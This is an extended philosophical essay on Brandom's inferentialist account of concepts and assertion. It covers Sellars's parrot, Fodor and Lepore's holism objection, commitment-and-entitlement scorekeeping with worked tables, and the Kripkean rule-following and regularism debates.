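Brandom says the parrot lacks the ability to treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured", and as incompatible with "That's green". A person who calls a scarf red will agree that it is coloured, can defend the claim by pointing out that it is scarlet, and will take the claim back on finding that the scarf is green. Brandom requires only the practical know-how to tell what follows from what, not the ability to state rules about colours.

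Teaching the parrot more words would not help. Suppose a trainer gives it a separate RDRD for each of the four sentences. In front of a scarlet scarf it now says "That's scarlet", "That's red" and "That's coloured", and it never says "That's green". Its noises fit the inferences, but only because each one is tied separately to the look of the scarf. If the trainer then puts the scarf in a closed box and says that it is scarlet, a person who can't see it will still conclude that it is red and not green, whereas the parrot has only a voice and a box to respond to.

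The trainer could also reward the parrot for saying "That's red" whenever it hears "That's scarlet". The parrot would then pass the box test for that pair of sentences. Sellars considers an account of concepts built only from associations between words and things and between words and other words, and calls it "impossibly crude and inadequate" even for the simplest concept. Among the views of material inference that he lists and rejects is one on which people's supposed inferences, too, are merely "activated associations which mimic inference". To say what separates an inference from a well-trained association, he and Brandom need an account of norms, which the two-ply account takes for granted.

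### How an uninferred report can depend on inference

Brandom argues that a report can be made without inference and still have content that depends on inference. Someone who sees a red scarf and says "That's red" has usually inferred nothing, since the sight of the scarf prompts the report directly. But the speaker has reported that the scarf is red, and on his view nobody can understand that content apart from its role as a possible premise and conclusion. Similarly, a footballer who deflects a shot into the net by reflex has not consulted the rules, but the deflection counts as a goal only because of them.

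Sellars similarly argues that knowing one fact can presuppose knowing others even if one hasn't inferred it from them. Many philosophers had assumed otherwise. Someone may be able to see that a scarf is red only because they know other things about colours, and still not infer its colour from them. If he is right, "I can just see it" can accurately describe how someone knows that the scarf is red, but it doesn't show that they could have known this without knowing anything else.

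### No single concept, and no language of reports alone

Brandom draws two consequences from the argument. The first is that nobody can have only one concept. To apply *red*, a person must be able to infer something from "That's red" or infer "That's red" from something else. Purely logical inferences, such as "That's red, so it is not the case that it isn't red", are not enough, because they work equally well for *square*. So the person needs a material inference that connects *red* to another concept, such as "That's red, so it's coloured" or "That's scarlet, so it's red".

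Strictly, this shows only that a person needs at least two concepts. Brandom says "many", which seems right for *red* but needs more argument. The argument also has an apparent gap, because he counts practical reasoning as well as theoretical. If a bird's pecking could itself be a conclusion drawn from "That's red", one concept might be enough. Brandom would answer that a practical conclusion involves a further concept, since he holds that nobody can intend to put a ball through a hoop without knowing what that would be. The bird would then need some idea of what it was trying to do.

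This consequence also makes learning harder to explain, because a child can't finish learning one concept before starting on the next. Brandom describes children who learn to sort lollipops into piles labelled with colour words, and only later form beliefs such as "That lollipop is purple". The sorting is easy to describe as training in an RDRD, but the move from sorting to belief is harder to describe. Fodor and Lepore complain that no philosopher they have come across has described how a child learns a first language without crediting the child with knowledge, beliefs or hypotheses from the start. Sellars warns against crediting the learner with an awareness that language is supposed to bring. His warning may be sound, but it doesn't describe how the child learns a language without that awareness.

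It also follows that no language could consist only of observation reports, because some sentences must have a use in inference before any can be used to report. Suppose a community had just three sentences, "That's red", "That's wet" and "That's hot", and used each only in response to what was in front of the speaker. Nobody ever drew a conclusion from one, supported one with another or withdrew one because of another. By premise 5, none of these utterances would apply a concept, so the community would have no reports at all.

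Brandom allows that a community might have no theoretical terms, meaning terms that people can apply only as the result of an inference, as physicists once did with the names of particles nobody could detect directly. People might be able to use every word in their language to report what they saw, so long as they could also use it in reasoning. The consequence does rule out the hope of some empiricists to start with reports of how things look or feel, understood entirely on their own, and build the rest of our knowledge on them, because even responses to one's own sensations would need inferential connections to count as reports.

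### If every inference counts, who shares a concept?

The best-known objection to inferentialism concerns its account of content. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, ask which inferences give a concept its content. Suppose that Clara infers "That tomato is ripe" from "That tomato is red", while Tom, who has grown a variety that reddens a week early, does not, and that they agree on every other inference. If all inferences count, "red" has a different inferential role for each of them, so they have different concepts. When Clara says "It's red" and Tom says "It isn't red", they don't contradict each other. And if Clara hears about Tom's variety and stops drawing the inference, she has swapped one concept for another rather than changed her mind about red tomatoes. Since no two people accept exactly the same inferences, no two people would share a concept.

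The alternative is to count only some inferences, which requires a way to choose them. Logical inferences are too few, since they don't distinguish "That's a cat" from "That's a mat". The traditional choice is *analytic* inferences, which are good because of what the words mean, such as "It's a cat, so it's an animal". But an inferentialist wants to explain meaning by inference, and so can't use meaning to choose the inferences. Many philosophers also follow W. V. Quine in doubting that there is a principled line between what is true by meaning and what is true because of how the world is. According to Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, supporters and critics of inferential theories typically agree that only such a line would explain how people communicate. Brandom is unusual in trying to explain communication without one.

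Brandom's choice of examples doesn't help his case. He says that people must endorse the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" in order to grasp the concepts. *Brandom's Burdens* has a good reply: thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not because of how anyone uses words. People are ignorant of a great deal about the world, so if having a concept meant mastering all the inferences that the world makes good, no human would have any concepts.

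Brandom also takes up Sellars's suggestion that the inferences that matter are those that support counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Fodor and Lepore reply that this includes too many inferences. Someone who knows at 6:30 that a train was due at 6:00 can infer that the train would already be in the station if it had been on time, but nobody needs to accept this inference to have the concept of a train. Brandom accepts that, on this proposal, each newly discovered law changes the concepts involved. Fodor and Lepore object that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered a fact about water, not about something else that replaced it when the law was discovered.

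Brandom's main reply is that a concept is a norm that sets which inferences are correct, and that a person can be subject to it without knowing all that it requires. He says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does, because she has mastered inferences that he can only approximate. But they share the concept, since the same inferences are correct for both. *Brandom's Burdens* answers that this replaces the question "which inferences?" with "which norms?". If one person thinks it correct to infer "animal" from "dog" and another does not, they would seem to follow different norms.

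That answer is too quick, because people can disagree about what a norm requires without having different norms. Two chess players who argue over whether a king can castle out of check are still playing the same game. But chess has a rule book to settle the dispute, and there is no such book for the use of "dog" or "tellurium". Brandom needs to explain what makes the metallurgist and the layman answerable to one standard rather than to two similar ones. He can't appeal to what each of them accepts, since that is where they differ. His reply shows that inferentialism can allow for shared concepts, but it doesn't establish which concepts people share.

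Brandom does better with communication, where people may not need to share a concept exactly. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, he distinguishes what someone says from what they are talking about. Clara can report, "Tom says of the tomato in my hand that it isn't red." This is a *de re* ascription, which picks out what the claim is about in the reporter's own terms. Clara can then ask what follows from Tom's claim given what she believes about that tomato, and whether she or Tom is right. They can disagree and learn from each other even though some of their inferences with "red" differ. The explanation works as long as both are talking about the same tomato, and their causal contact with it seems to secure that at least as much as their inferences do.

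Even if we agreed on a list of inferences, we would still have to say what it is to grasp them. Brandom's model is the logical word "and". Anyone committed to P and to Q is committed to "P and Q", and anyone committed to "P and Q" is committed to both. Fodor and Lepore point out that this rule uses the concept of conjunction, so nobody could acquire the concept by learning the rule. If grasping the rule is just behaving in accordance with it, the same behaviour fits every equivalent rule, and nothing determines which of them is the content. Brandom can partly answer this with Frege's view that an active sentence, such as "The Greeks defeated the Persians", has the same conceptual content as its passive counterpart because people can draw the same inferences from both. By that standard, rules that license exactly the same inferences give "and" the same content, so Brandom need not choose between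 them. Fodor and Lepore also object that the inferential role of a sentence can't be computed from the roles of its words, though McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, argues that a theory like Brandom's can meet this objection.

None of this shows that the parrot makes a judgment. The holism objection is a problem for the claim that inferential role determines *which* concept a person has. It doesn't affect the requirement that a judgment have some place in inference, because a person might need some inferences with "red" even if there is no particular inference that everyone needs. Nor does it affect the two consequences, since both follow from the requirement.

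### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A critic might say that premise 5 is true only because of what Brandom means by "concept". As Dretske uses the word, a creature can apply a concept without inferring anything. If "concept" means something with a role in giving and asking for reasons, then the parrot has no concepts, but Dretske can accept that without giving up his view.

Elsewhere, Brandom refuses to define belief as something for which the believer can give a reason, because this would beg the question against those who think that a reliable belief held without reasons can be knowledge. He therefore has to explain why building inference into the definition of "concept" is any better. He answers that his opponents still say that knowledge is a kind of belief, so they must distinguish beliefs from the rusting of iron. Anyone who refuses to draw this distinction, he says, has changed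 the subject. He allows that one might draw it differently, but is not aware of a "plausible competitor".

Other theories also exclude iron, however. Dretske's appeals to learning, Millikan's to past success and Bennett's to varied behaviour. In a footnote, Brandom says that theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's are weakest at distinguishing beliefs from other states that indicate something. That is a fair complaint about the state in the parrot's brain, which on Dretske's account represents red even if the bird can use it only to earn a seed. But the complaint doesn't show that the state has no content.

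The charge of circularity does little to weaken the argument about judgment. To judge is to take something to be the case in a way that can serve as a reason, so a response that could never support anything or need support would not be a judgment, however one defines a concept. The charge is more serious for the argument about content, since Brandom gives no independent reason to deny that a state could represent red without any role in reasoning. It is also serious for Sellars's further claim that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word. Premise 5 is about inference and does not mention words, so Sellars would need another argument to exclude a creature that could infer but not speak.

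## What commitment and entitlement add to inference

A claim's inferential role determines what someone says, but not whether they assert it. "The ball is scarlet" has the same inferential role whether Ann asserts it or only says, "If the ball is scarlet, it's red."

In *Asserting*, first published in 1983, Brandom (2019) tries to explain what makes a response an assertion. Older theories explained judgment as predicating, such as classifying the ball as scarlet. Frege's point about conditionals defeats them, because Ann predicates scarlet of the ball even in an "if" clause, where she doesn't judge that it is scarlet. Brandom accepts Frege's early view that to assert something is to put it forward as true, but asks what one does in putting it forward as true. He answers that one offers it to other people as a premise.

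### A licence and a responsibility

When Ann says simply "The ball is scarlet", she gives her hearers permission to repeat the claim and draw conclusions from it. Brandom compares this to buying a theatre ticket, which entitles someone to a seat. But a ticket is worth having only if people without one may not sit down. If people may already assert whatever they like, Ann's permission gives them nothing, and if they need permission, it is unclear who gave Ann permission to make her claim.

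His solution is that Ann also takes on a responsibility to show that she is entitled to her claim if someone challenges it. Until then, the claim stands. To meet a challenge she will have to assert something else, which someone may challenge in turn, and nothing determines in advance where this has to stop. The regress is not vicious, because on this account claims start out in good standing, and people can be entitled to them before they have finished defending them.

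The licence and the responsibility depend on each other. If Ben repeats Ann's claim and somebody asks him for a reason, he can refer them to Ann. If Ann then can't defend the claim, Ben can no longer rely on her and has to defend it himself. Ann's only penalty is that her word stops counting as a reason for anyone else. The account also explains why an actor on stage asserts nothing to the audience, because he licenses only the other characters to draw conclusions.

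Some people make assertions but refuse the responsibility to justify them. A pope may speak with an authority that believers don't question, and an enthusiast may insist on a claim while admitting that he can't justify it. Brandom counts both as making assertions, but thinks such cases depend on ordinary ones, since the pope gives believers something to cite when people challenge *them*. This is plausible for the pope but less so for the enthusiast, because few of his hearers will think that his word entitles them to anything. Brandom has to hold that the enthusiast makes an assertion because he offers a licence, even if nobody accepts it.

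### Two statuses and three relations

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) turned this account of one speech act into a general theory of language, which his *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015) summarizes. The theory starts from two normative statuses, which concern what people ought to do or may do, not only what they tend to do. *Commitment* is being bound to a claim and to what follows from it, whether or not one notices. *Entitlement* is having the right to a commitment, which can come from reasons, reliability or another person's word.

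People can have commitments they are not entitled to. Someone might promise to work in the office all day tomorrow and also to drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. Each promise binds them, but they aren't entitled to either. Similarly, two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

Brandom sees this as an advantage over theories that define a belief by what it causes. If two beliefs partly consist in causing behaviours that can't occur together, it is hard to see how one person could have both, though people hold inconsistent beliefs all the time. On his view they have simply taken on more than they can defend, as the person with two promises has. (Whether a commitment could itself consist in a set of dispositions is a separate dispute.)

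The two statuses give Brandom three relations between claims. The first is incompatibility. The second is *commitment-preserving inference*, in which anyone committed to the premise is committed to the conclusion, as in "The ball is scarlet, so it's red." Such inferences can rely on the beliefs of the person judging them. If Dora thinks every scarlet ball in the club belongs to Priya, she will take Ann to be committed to the claim that the ball is Priya's, even if Ann has never heard of Priya.

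The third is *entitlement-preserving inference*, in which entitlement to the premise gives someone entitlement to the conclusion, provided nothing else counts against it. An example is "The label on the box says 'scarlet', so the ball is scarlet." Anyone who has read the label has a reason to accept the conclusion but isn't bound to, because they may have evidence for a different conclusion. An order form that lists only crimson balls would entitle someone to conclude that the ball is crimson. Both inferences are good of their kind, even though their conclusions can't both be true.

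### How "scarlet" entails "red"

Brandom also defines entailment by incompatibility. Take a ball that has only one colour, or none, and suppose that the claims people can make about it exclude one another as follows:

| Claim | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "It's scarlet" | crimson, green, colourless |
| "It's red" | green, colourless |
| "It's coloured" | colourless |

A claim *p* entails a claim *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. If I(*p*) is the set of claims incompatible with *p*, the condition is that I(*q*) is contained in I(*p*). Here

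I(coloured) = {colourless}

I(red) = {green, colourless}

I(scarlet) = {crimson, green, colourless}

Each set contains the one above it, so "scarlet" entails "red" and "red" entails "coloured". The reverse entailments fail. For example, "red" doesn't entail "scarlet", because "crimson" is incompatible with "scarlet" but not with "red". The two valid entailments also hold in counterfactual cases, so if a green ball were scarlet, it would be red.

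The definition works only if there are enough claims to compare. If the language had no word for crimson or any other shade of red besides scarlet, "scarlet" and "red" would exclude exactly the same claims, and each would entail the other. Brandom can say that the definition applies to the whole language rather than to the words one speaker knows, so Ann doesn't lose the difference between scarlet and red by forgetting the word "crimson".

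So far this concerns only which claims exclude which. It doesn't yet explain why Ann, in saying "It's scarlet", commits herself to "It's red". Brandom argues for that as follows:

1. Anyone committed to "It's scarlet" is responsible for answering appropriate challenges to it.
2. To challenge "It's red" is to assert something incompatible with it, such as "It's green", with some entitlement.
3. Everything incompatible with "It's red" is incompatible with "It's scarlet".
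4. So every challenge to "It's red" is also a challenge to "It's scarlet", and Ann can't defend "scarlet" without being able to defend "red".

When Ann says "It's scarlet", she also licenses others to say "It's red". People who repeat "It's scarlet" may refer challenges to her, and those include every challenge to "It's red". A similar argument shows that every commitment-preserving inference also preserves entitlement. Some inferences preserve entitlement but not commitment, as the example of the label on the box shows.

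The argument derives an obligation in reasoning from what people owe one another when they disagree. Brandom needs this derivation to connect content with force. The argument depends on step 2, according to which one can challenge a claim only by asserting a rival one.

### Keeping score

On this account, taking part in a conversation means keeping track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. When someone makes an assertion, a scorekeeper adds the commitments that follow from it, then adds the entitlements that follow, and then removes any entitlement incompatible with the speaker's commitments.

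Suppose that Ann reads the label on a closed box and says "It's scarlet", and Ben repeats this to a friend on the phone. Dora, who has seen the order form, says "It's crimson". Ann answers that the label was on this very box, and Dora accepts that and withdraws her claim. Then Ann opens the box, looks at the ball and says "It's green". Dora's score for the colour of the ball runs like this:

| Move | Ann is committed to | Ann is entitled to | Ben is committed to | Ben is entitled to |
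|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "It's scarlet" | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | nothing | scarlet, red, coloured |
| Ben: "It's scarlet" | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured |
| Dora: "It's crimson" | scarlet, red, coloured | red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | red, coloured |
| Ann cites the label | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured |
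| Ann: "It's green" | scarlet, red, green, coloured | coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | coloured |
| Ann withdraws "scarlet" | green, coloured | green, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | coloured |

Ann's first claim entitles Ben to repeat it but doesn't commit him to doing so. Dora's challenge affects only "scarlet". Ann and Ben are still entitled to "red" and "coloured", because "crimson" entails both.

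When Ann says "It's green", she adds a commitment and keeps her old ones. "Green" excludes "scarlet" and "red", and each of them excludes "green", so she is entitled to none of the three. She is still entitled to "coloured", since she isn't committed to anything that excludes it. That seems right, because the ball is coloured whichever claim she gives up. Ben loses his entitlement to "scarlet" too, because he can no longer refer a challenge to Ann, and Dora gives no weight to the label now that the box is open.

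The score doesn't require Ann to give up "scarlet" rather than "green". Brandom describes a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli*, which doesn't hold a certain purple stain, and then sees the sample turn purple. She isn't entitled to either of her conflicting claims, but she may suspect that someone misdescribed the symptoms or misapplied the stain. Ann could similarly have suspected the light in the room. Because her two claims are incompatible, she has to change something, but she needs other knowledge to decide what.

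In the last row Ben is still committed to "scarlet", because Ann can withdraw only her own claim. Ann has now licensed her hearers to say "It's green", but Ben isn't entitled to say it until he gives up "scarlet". He has done nothing foolish, but he still needs to correct what he told his friend on the phone.

The friend, who hasn't heard about the open box, still takes Ben to be entitled to his claim. Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, contrasts Brandom's model with an earlier one by the philosopher David Lewis, in which each conversation has a single score, as a baseball game does. In Brandom's model, every participant keeps a score for everyone, and the scores can differ. Dora may even keep two scores for Ann, one based only on what Ann accepts and one based on what Dora herself believes. Ann's first claim commits her to the ball being Priya's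 in the second score but not in the first.

If Ann had opened the box alone and said nothing, she would still have made a judgment and had the same conflict to resolve, though she would have licensed nobody. In *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality*, Brandom (2014) finds this idea in Kant, for whom a person who judges takes on the continuing task of drawing the consequences of their judgments, finding reasons for them, and rejecting what is incompatible with them.

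### Inferences that new information can defeat

Ann's inference from the label to the colour of the ball was reasonable until she opened the box, but it isn't an entailment as defined by incompatibility, because "It's green" is incompatible with "It's scarlet" but not with "The label says 'scarlet'". The inference from "scarlet" to "red" stays good whatever else Ann learns, whereas the inference from the label fails if she learns that someone put the balls back in the wrong boxes. It is good again if she learns that someone has since corrected the mistake. Much ordinary and scientific reasoning can also fail or become good again as we learn more.

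*Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom, builds a logic on such inferences and defines implication directly in terms of commitment and entitlement. A set of premises implies a claim when anyone committed to accepting all the premises is not entitled to reject the claim. The premises are incompatible with the claim when such a person is not entitled to accept it. Neither definition requires an implication to still hold when another premise is added.

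Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, holds that the logical word "if" lets people state a connection that they could otherwise only act on. Dora already treats Ann's "scarlet" as committing Ann to "red", and with "if" Dora can say so. In the 2024 logic, a set of premises implies "if A, then B" exactly when those premises together with A imply B. So Ben, who knows of no mix-up, may say "If the label says 'scarlet', the ball is scarlet", but someone who knows of one may not. Adding logical words doesn't change which inferences among ordinary claims are good.

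A theory in which further premises can defeat a good inference is more realistic than one in which every good inference holds whatever premises are added. But it makes the inferential role of a claim more complicated, because the role now includes which premises would defeat each inference. Two people are even less likely to agree on the whole role, so Fodor and Lepore's question about how people share concepts becomes harder to answer.

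### The parrot's score

The trained parrot is in front of an open box with a scarlet ball in it. It says "That's red", and Dora has to decide what to write in its column. If she has watched it for a while, she may conclude that the ball is red and tell Ben so. The new commitment is then hers. If Ben has reason to think that the ball is green, Dora has to answer him. She can't refer him to the parrot and can only cite its track record.

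Dora would use Ann's report differently from the parrot's noise. For Brandom, taking someone to be a reliable reporter means inferring from *their* commitment to a claim that one may make it oneself. Dora starts from a claim Ann has made and can answer for, whereas with the parrot she starts from a noise that usually occurs near red things.

Suppose the parrot has also learnt to say "That's green", and makes both noises at the same ball. A person who did this would have to take one of them back, but the parrot has made no claim to take back. Its trainer would conclude only that the training hadn't worked.

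Dora could write "red" and "coloured" in the parrot's column, but the entries would never make any difference, because the parrot will not defend the claim, withdraw it, or say who told it so. This is a good reason to leave the column empty, but it is a reason about how parrots behave, so one might suspect that a commitment is only a certain pattern of behaviour.

### What John withholds in the tie shop

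The score also helps explain what changes when Sellars's John learns not to trust his eye for colour under the new electric lights. When he says of a tie in daylight "It's green", a scorekeeper adds "green" and "coloured" to John's commitments and may repeat the claim on his authority. John has to withdraw the claim if the tie turns out to be blue. Under the lights the tie prompts the same response in him, but he says "It looks green". The scorekeeper now adds neither commitment, and nobody may say "It's green" on John's authority. If the tie turns out to be blue, he has no claim about its colour to withdraw.

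A parrot could learn to say "That's green" in daylight and "That looks green" under artificial light. But it wouldn't be withholding endorsement when it said "That looks green", because it endorsed nothing when it said "That's green".

John probably commits himself to something when he says the tie looks green. A colleague standing next to him could reply "No, it looks blue", and John could lie about how the tie looks to him, so he seems to make some claim about its appearance. Brandom can accept this and still distinguish response from endorsement, because the distinction requires only that John not commit himself to the tie's *being* green. But Brandom then loses his explanation of why people are never wrong about how things look, since it depended on their making no claim.

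### Guessing, supposing and asserting

"It looks green" is one of many ways to say less than "It's green". Labinaz compares the sentence "The red pen is on the wooden table in the kitchen" with versions that add "probably", "might be", "I suppose", "I guess" or "I am certain". The versions differ in how a hearer may respond. After the plain sentence, the hearer may ask "How do you know?" and may repeat the claim. After "probably", the fitting question is "What makes you think so?", and the hearer may pass on only a weaker claim, while a speaker who guesses needs no evidence.

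Labinaz argues that Brandom's model cannot represent these differences. Its three relations either hold or don't, so a speaker is either fully committed to the claim that the pen is on the table or not committed to it. If Ann guesses that the ball is scarlet, her score on the ball's colour is the same as if she had said nothing. But guessing differs from saying nothing, because her guess is wrong if the ball is green.

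One of Labinaz's supporting arguments is mistaken. He wants to show that "I think the pen is on the table" does not entail "The pen is on the table", and points out that "I do not exist" is incompatible with the first but not with the second. By Brandom's definition, that shows that the second does not entail the first. His conclusion is still correct, because "The table is bare" is incompatible with the second but not with the first.

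A defender of Brandom can say that weaker speech acts are assertions of weaker contents. Someone who says "The pen might be on the table" asserts that this is possible, and has to defend only that. Labinaz objects that nobody has said what such a speaker is committed to, and that the proposal does not cover "I guess" and "I suppose", which change the act rather than the content. The first objection seems weak, because if Ann says "The ball might be scarlet", she is committed to "The ball might be red", and her claim is incompatible with "The ball is certainly green". A scorekeeper can record both.

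His point about guessing is much stronger. Brandom explains commitment to a claim as the authority to license others and the responsibility to defend the claim, so if a guess involves neither, it is hard to see what commitment remains. Labinaz prefers an account based on the work of J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who founded speech act theory. On this account, assertion is a procedure with several parts. The speaker should be in a position to know what she says, commits herself to its truth, and believes it. Each part can vary in strength independently. Someone who guesses is still committed to the truth of what she says but need not be in a position to know it.

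The criticism shows that Brandom's model is an incomplete account of what people do with sentences, but it doesn't undermine the contrast with the parrot, which neither guesses nor asserts. It matters more for speakers who can clearly handle content but say things whose force is in doubt. Some people think machines are like this.

### Whether asserting also needs questions

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* describes a simple practice in which people can only make assertions, and they challenge a claim by asserting something incompatible with it. Millson (2014) argues in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons* that nobody in such a practice would ever have to give a reason, and that it would therefore contain no assertions by Brandom's own standard.

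The difficulty is that incompatibility is symmetrical. Suppose Ann says "It's scarlet" and Dora says "It's crimson", neither has given a reason for anything so far, and Ben is keeping score. Both claims start out in good standing, so each is a legitimate challenge to the other, and both should lose that standing. But then neither is a legitimate challenge, so neither should have lost it. Ben has no grounds for requiring a reason from either woman. Millson calls this "justificatory stalemate".

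In the longer score above, Ann had a label to cite and Dora had an order form. Millson considers the reply that such earlier reasons can break the tie. He answers that people must have given them either unprompted, in which case nobody required them, or in response to an even earlier challenge, which needs the same explanation. Neither case explains how anyone first came to owe a reason. He also thinks that allowing Ann to offer a reason doesn't help, because the practice was supposed to make her responsible for giving one.

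Brandom has two better replies. In his 2015 summary, a challenger needs only *prima facie* entitlement, which is the entitlement a claim has before anyone weighs what counts against it. Ann's and Dora's claims count against each other, but both had this entitlement to begin with, so both challenges are legitimate and each woman has to give a reason or lose her authority. Brandom also lets a scorekeeper treat some speakers as more reliable than others. If Ann is looking at the ball and Dora is in the next room, Ben has a reason to side with Ann before anyone gives an argument. So Millson hasn't shown that assertion is impossible without questions.

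He is more convincing when he claims that a practice of giving and asking for reasons ought to include a way of asking for them. Someone who asks "Why do you think it's scarlet?" requests a reason without claiming that the ball is some other colour. If people could challenge only by making rival assertions, someone with no opinion about the ball could never ask Ann to justify hers. Others have noticed the same gap, and Labinaz mentions Catarina Dutilh Novaes's proposal to add an act of doubting.

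Adding questions would improve the model, but it would undermine the argument that commitment to "scarlet" brings commitment to "red". That argument assumed that anyone who challenges "red" does so by asserting something incompatible with it, and so challenges "scarlet" too. But "Why do you think it's red?" isn't incompatible with anything, and Ann can answer it by saying that the ball is scarlet. She needs a different answer to "Why do you think it's scarlet?" Anyone who adds questions therefore needs another explanation of why a person who says "scarlet" must also answer for "red".

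## Whether a disposition to infer is already a commitment

A patient trainer could teach a parrot to respond to sentences as well as colours. Suppose the parrot learns to say "That's coloured" whenever it or anyone else has just said "That's red", even if nothing red is in view. It also learns never to say "That's green" after "That's red", even when offered seeds to do so. This parrot would pass the test with the closed box, at least for these sentences.

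The improved parrot has some of what Brandom said the ordinary one lacked. It goes from one sentence to another, and it treats two sentences as excluding each other, at least in the sense that it never produces one after the other. It may have committed itself to the scarf's being coloured, or it may just have more RDRDs, with sentences as the stimuli.

*Regularism* is the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. For a regularist, those two descriptions can both be true. But suppose that after 300 successful trials the bird hears "That's red" and says nothing. The trainer will probably conclude that the training has worn off. If Clara calls a scarf red but won't agree that it's coloured, her friends will think she has made a mistake, and that she ought either to agree or to take back "red". A regularist has to explain that "ought" in terms of what Clara and her friends tend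 to do. Brandom argues in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* that those tendencies can't explain it.

### Why people cannot always consult a rule

Brandom rejects *regulism*, his name for the view that norms always take the form of explicit rules, because of a regress he finds in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A regulist might say that Clara, unlike the bird, knows and applies a rule such as "If something is red, it's coloured". Anandi Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, illustrates the regress with the word "green". The rule is to apply "green" to green things, but someone could take the rule to mean that "green" applies to green things examined before tomorrow, and to blue things after that. We could add a rule for interpreting the first rule to exclude this reading, but someone could misread that one too.

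Inference leads to an even simpler regress, which Lewis Carroll published in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. Clara accepts "That's red" and "If something is red, it's coloured". She still has to infer "That's coloured". If she needs another rule to do this, such as "Anyone who accepts both of those must accept that it's coloured", she now has three sentences and still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

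In his 1954 essay "Some Reflections on Language Games", Sellars raised a related difficulty about learning. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, and the rules were sentences, a child would have to understand one language before learning any.

Brandom concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anyone states them. If so, the improved parrot can't be excluded just because it goes from "red" to "coloured" without consulting anything, since Clara must at some point do the same.

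### Plus and quus

Regularism may now look like the obvious alternative. The best-known argument against it comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has done plenty of addition but has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should have said 5. According to the sceptic, she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

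x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far has the same answer under either rule, so her past answers can't show which one she was following. She might reply that she learnt to add by counting. If she puts 68 marbles with 57 and counts the heap, she gets 125. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she always meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it. In that case, to quount it is to say 5.

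The sceptic's story is absurd, and Kripke doesn't think anyone means quus. The challenge is to say which fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. A complete film of her past sums wouldn't show that fact.

The improved parrot's 300 trials fit "After 'red', say 'coloured'". They also fit "After 'red', say 'coloured' for the first 300 trials, and then keep quiet". By the second rule, the bird did exactly the right thing on trial 301. The seeds don't help, since the trainer's 300 rewards fit both rules as well. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, and concludes that there is "no such thing as *the* pattern" in a stretch of past behaviour. (The disjunction problem raised a similar question about what a reliable inner state means.)

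Even if we could pick out a single pattern, that wouldn't show that anyone was following a rule. Thunder regularly follows lightning, but nobody would call lightning without thunder a mistake. Sellars uses this comparison to argue against the thermometer view of "This is green". On that view, he says, speakers follow a rule only in the sense that their utterances are instances of a uniformity. This uniformity would differ from that of lightning and thunder only in being acquired, but the improved parrot's uniformity is acquired too.

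### How dispositions lose mistakes

A regularist can answer Kripke by appealing to what people *would* do as well as what they have done. Before anyone asked the woman for 68 + 57, it was true that she would say 125. There was also a fact about what the parrot would do on trial 301 before that trial took place. Dispositions cover cases that haven't come up, so they can distinguish plus from quus where a record of past behaviour can't.

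Brandom objects that this leaves no distinction between right and wrong, because "whatever one is disposed to do counts for that reason as right" (quoted in Hattiangadi). Suppose a man always forgets to carry the one when adding 68 and 57, and so would say 115. If by "plus" he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means a function that gives 115 for those numbers, and his answer is right.

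Kripke also objects that some numbers are so long that the man would die before he finished reading them. He therefore has no disposition to give their sum, but if he means plus, there is a correct answer. Kripke's other objection is that what the man means by "plus" is supposed to determine what he *should* say, and his disposition determines only what he will say.

Sellars thought that no account of this kind could work. Near the start of his 1956 essay, he claims that nobody can analyse facts about knowledge into facts of other kinds, however many "subjunctives and hypotheticals" they use. Claims about what someone would do if asked are such subjunctives. He compares the attempt to the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed mistake of defining "good" in non-moral terms such as "pleasant". He introduces the claim there as a theme and does not yet argue for it.

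### Statuses that people create

Brandom answers that people create normative statuses, such as being committed or entitled, by treating one another as having them. His example in *Making It Explicit* is taking the queen's shilling. A man in eighteenth-century England could enlist by accepting a coin from a recruiting officer, even if he didn't understand what accepting it meant. Taking the coin made him a soldier because other people would now treat him as bound to serve and punish him if he left, not because of anything in his own dispositions.

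Hattiangadi separates three steps in Brandom's explanation. Brandom first explains having a status, such as being committed or entitled, in terms of people attributing it. He then explains attributing a status in terms of a practical attitude, that of treating someone as committed or entitled in what one does, without necessarily thinking that they are. Finally, he explains that attitude, at least to begin with, as a willingness to impose sanctions.

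Some sanctions only cause pain. In one of Brandom's examples, people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree, and the community beats anyone who enters without one. But the community might instead forbid the offender to attend a festival, which changes what he is permitted to do. The penalty for an assertion the speaker can't defend is also a change in status, because he loses authority.

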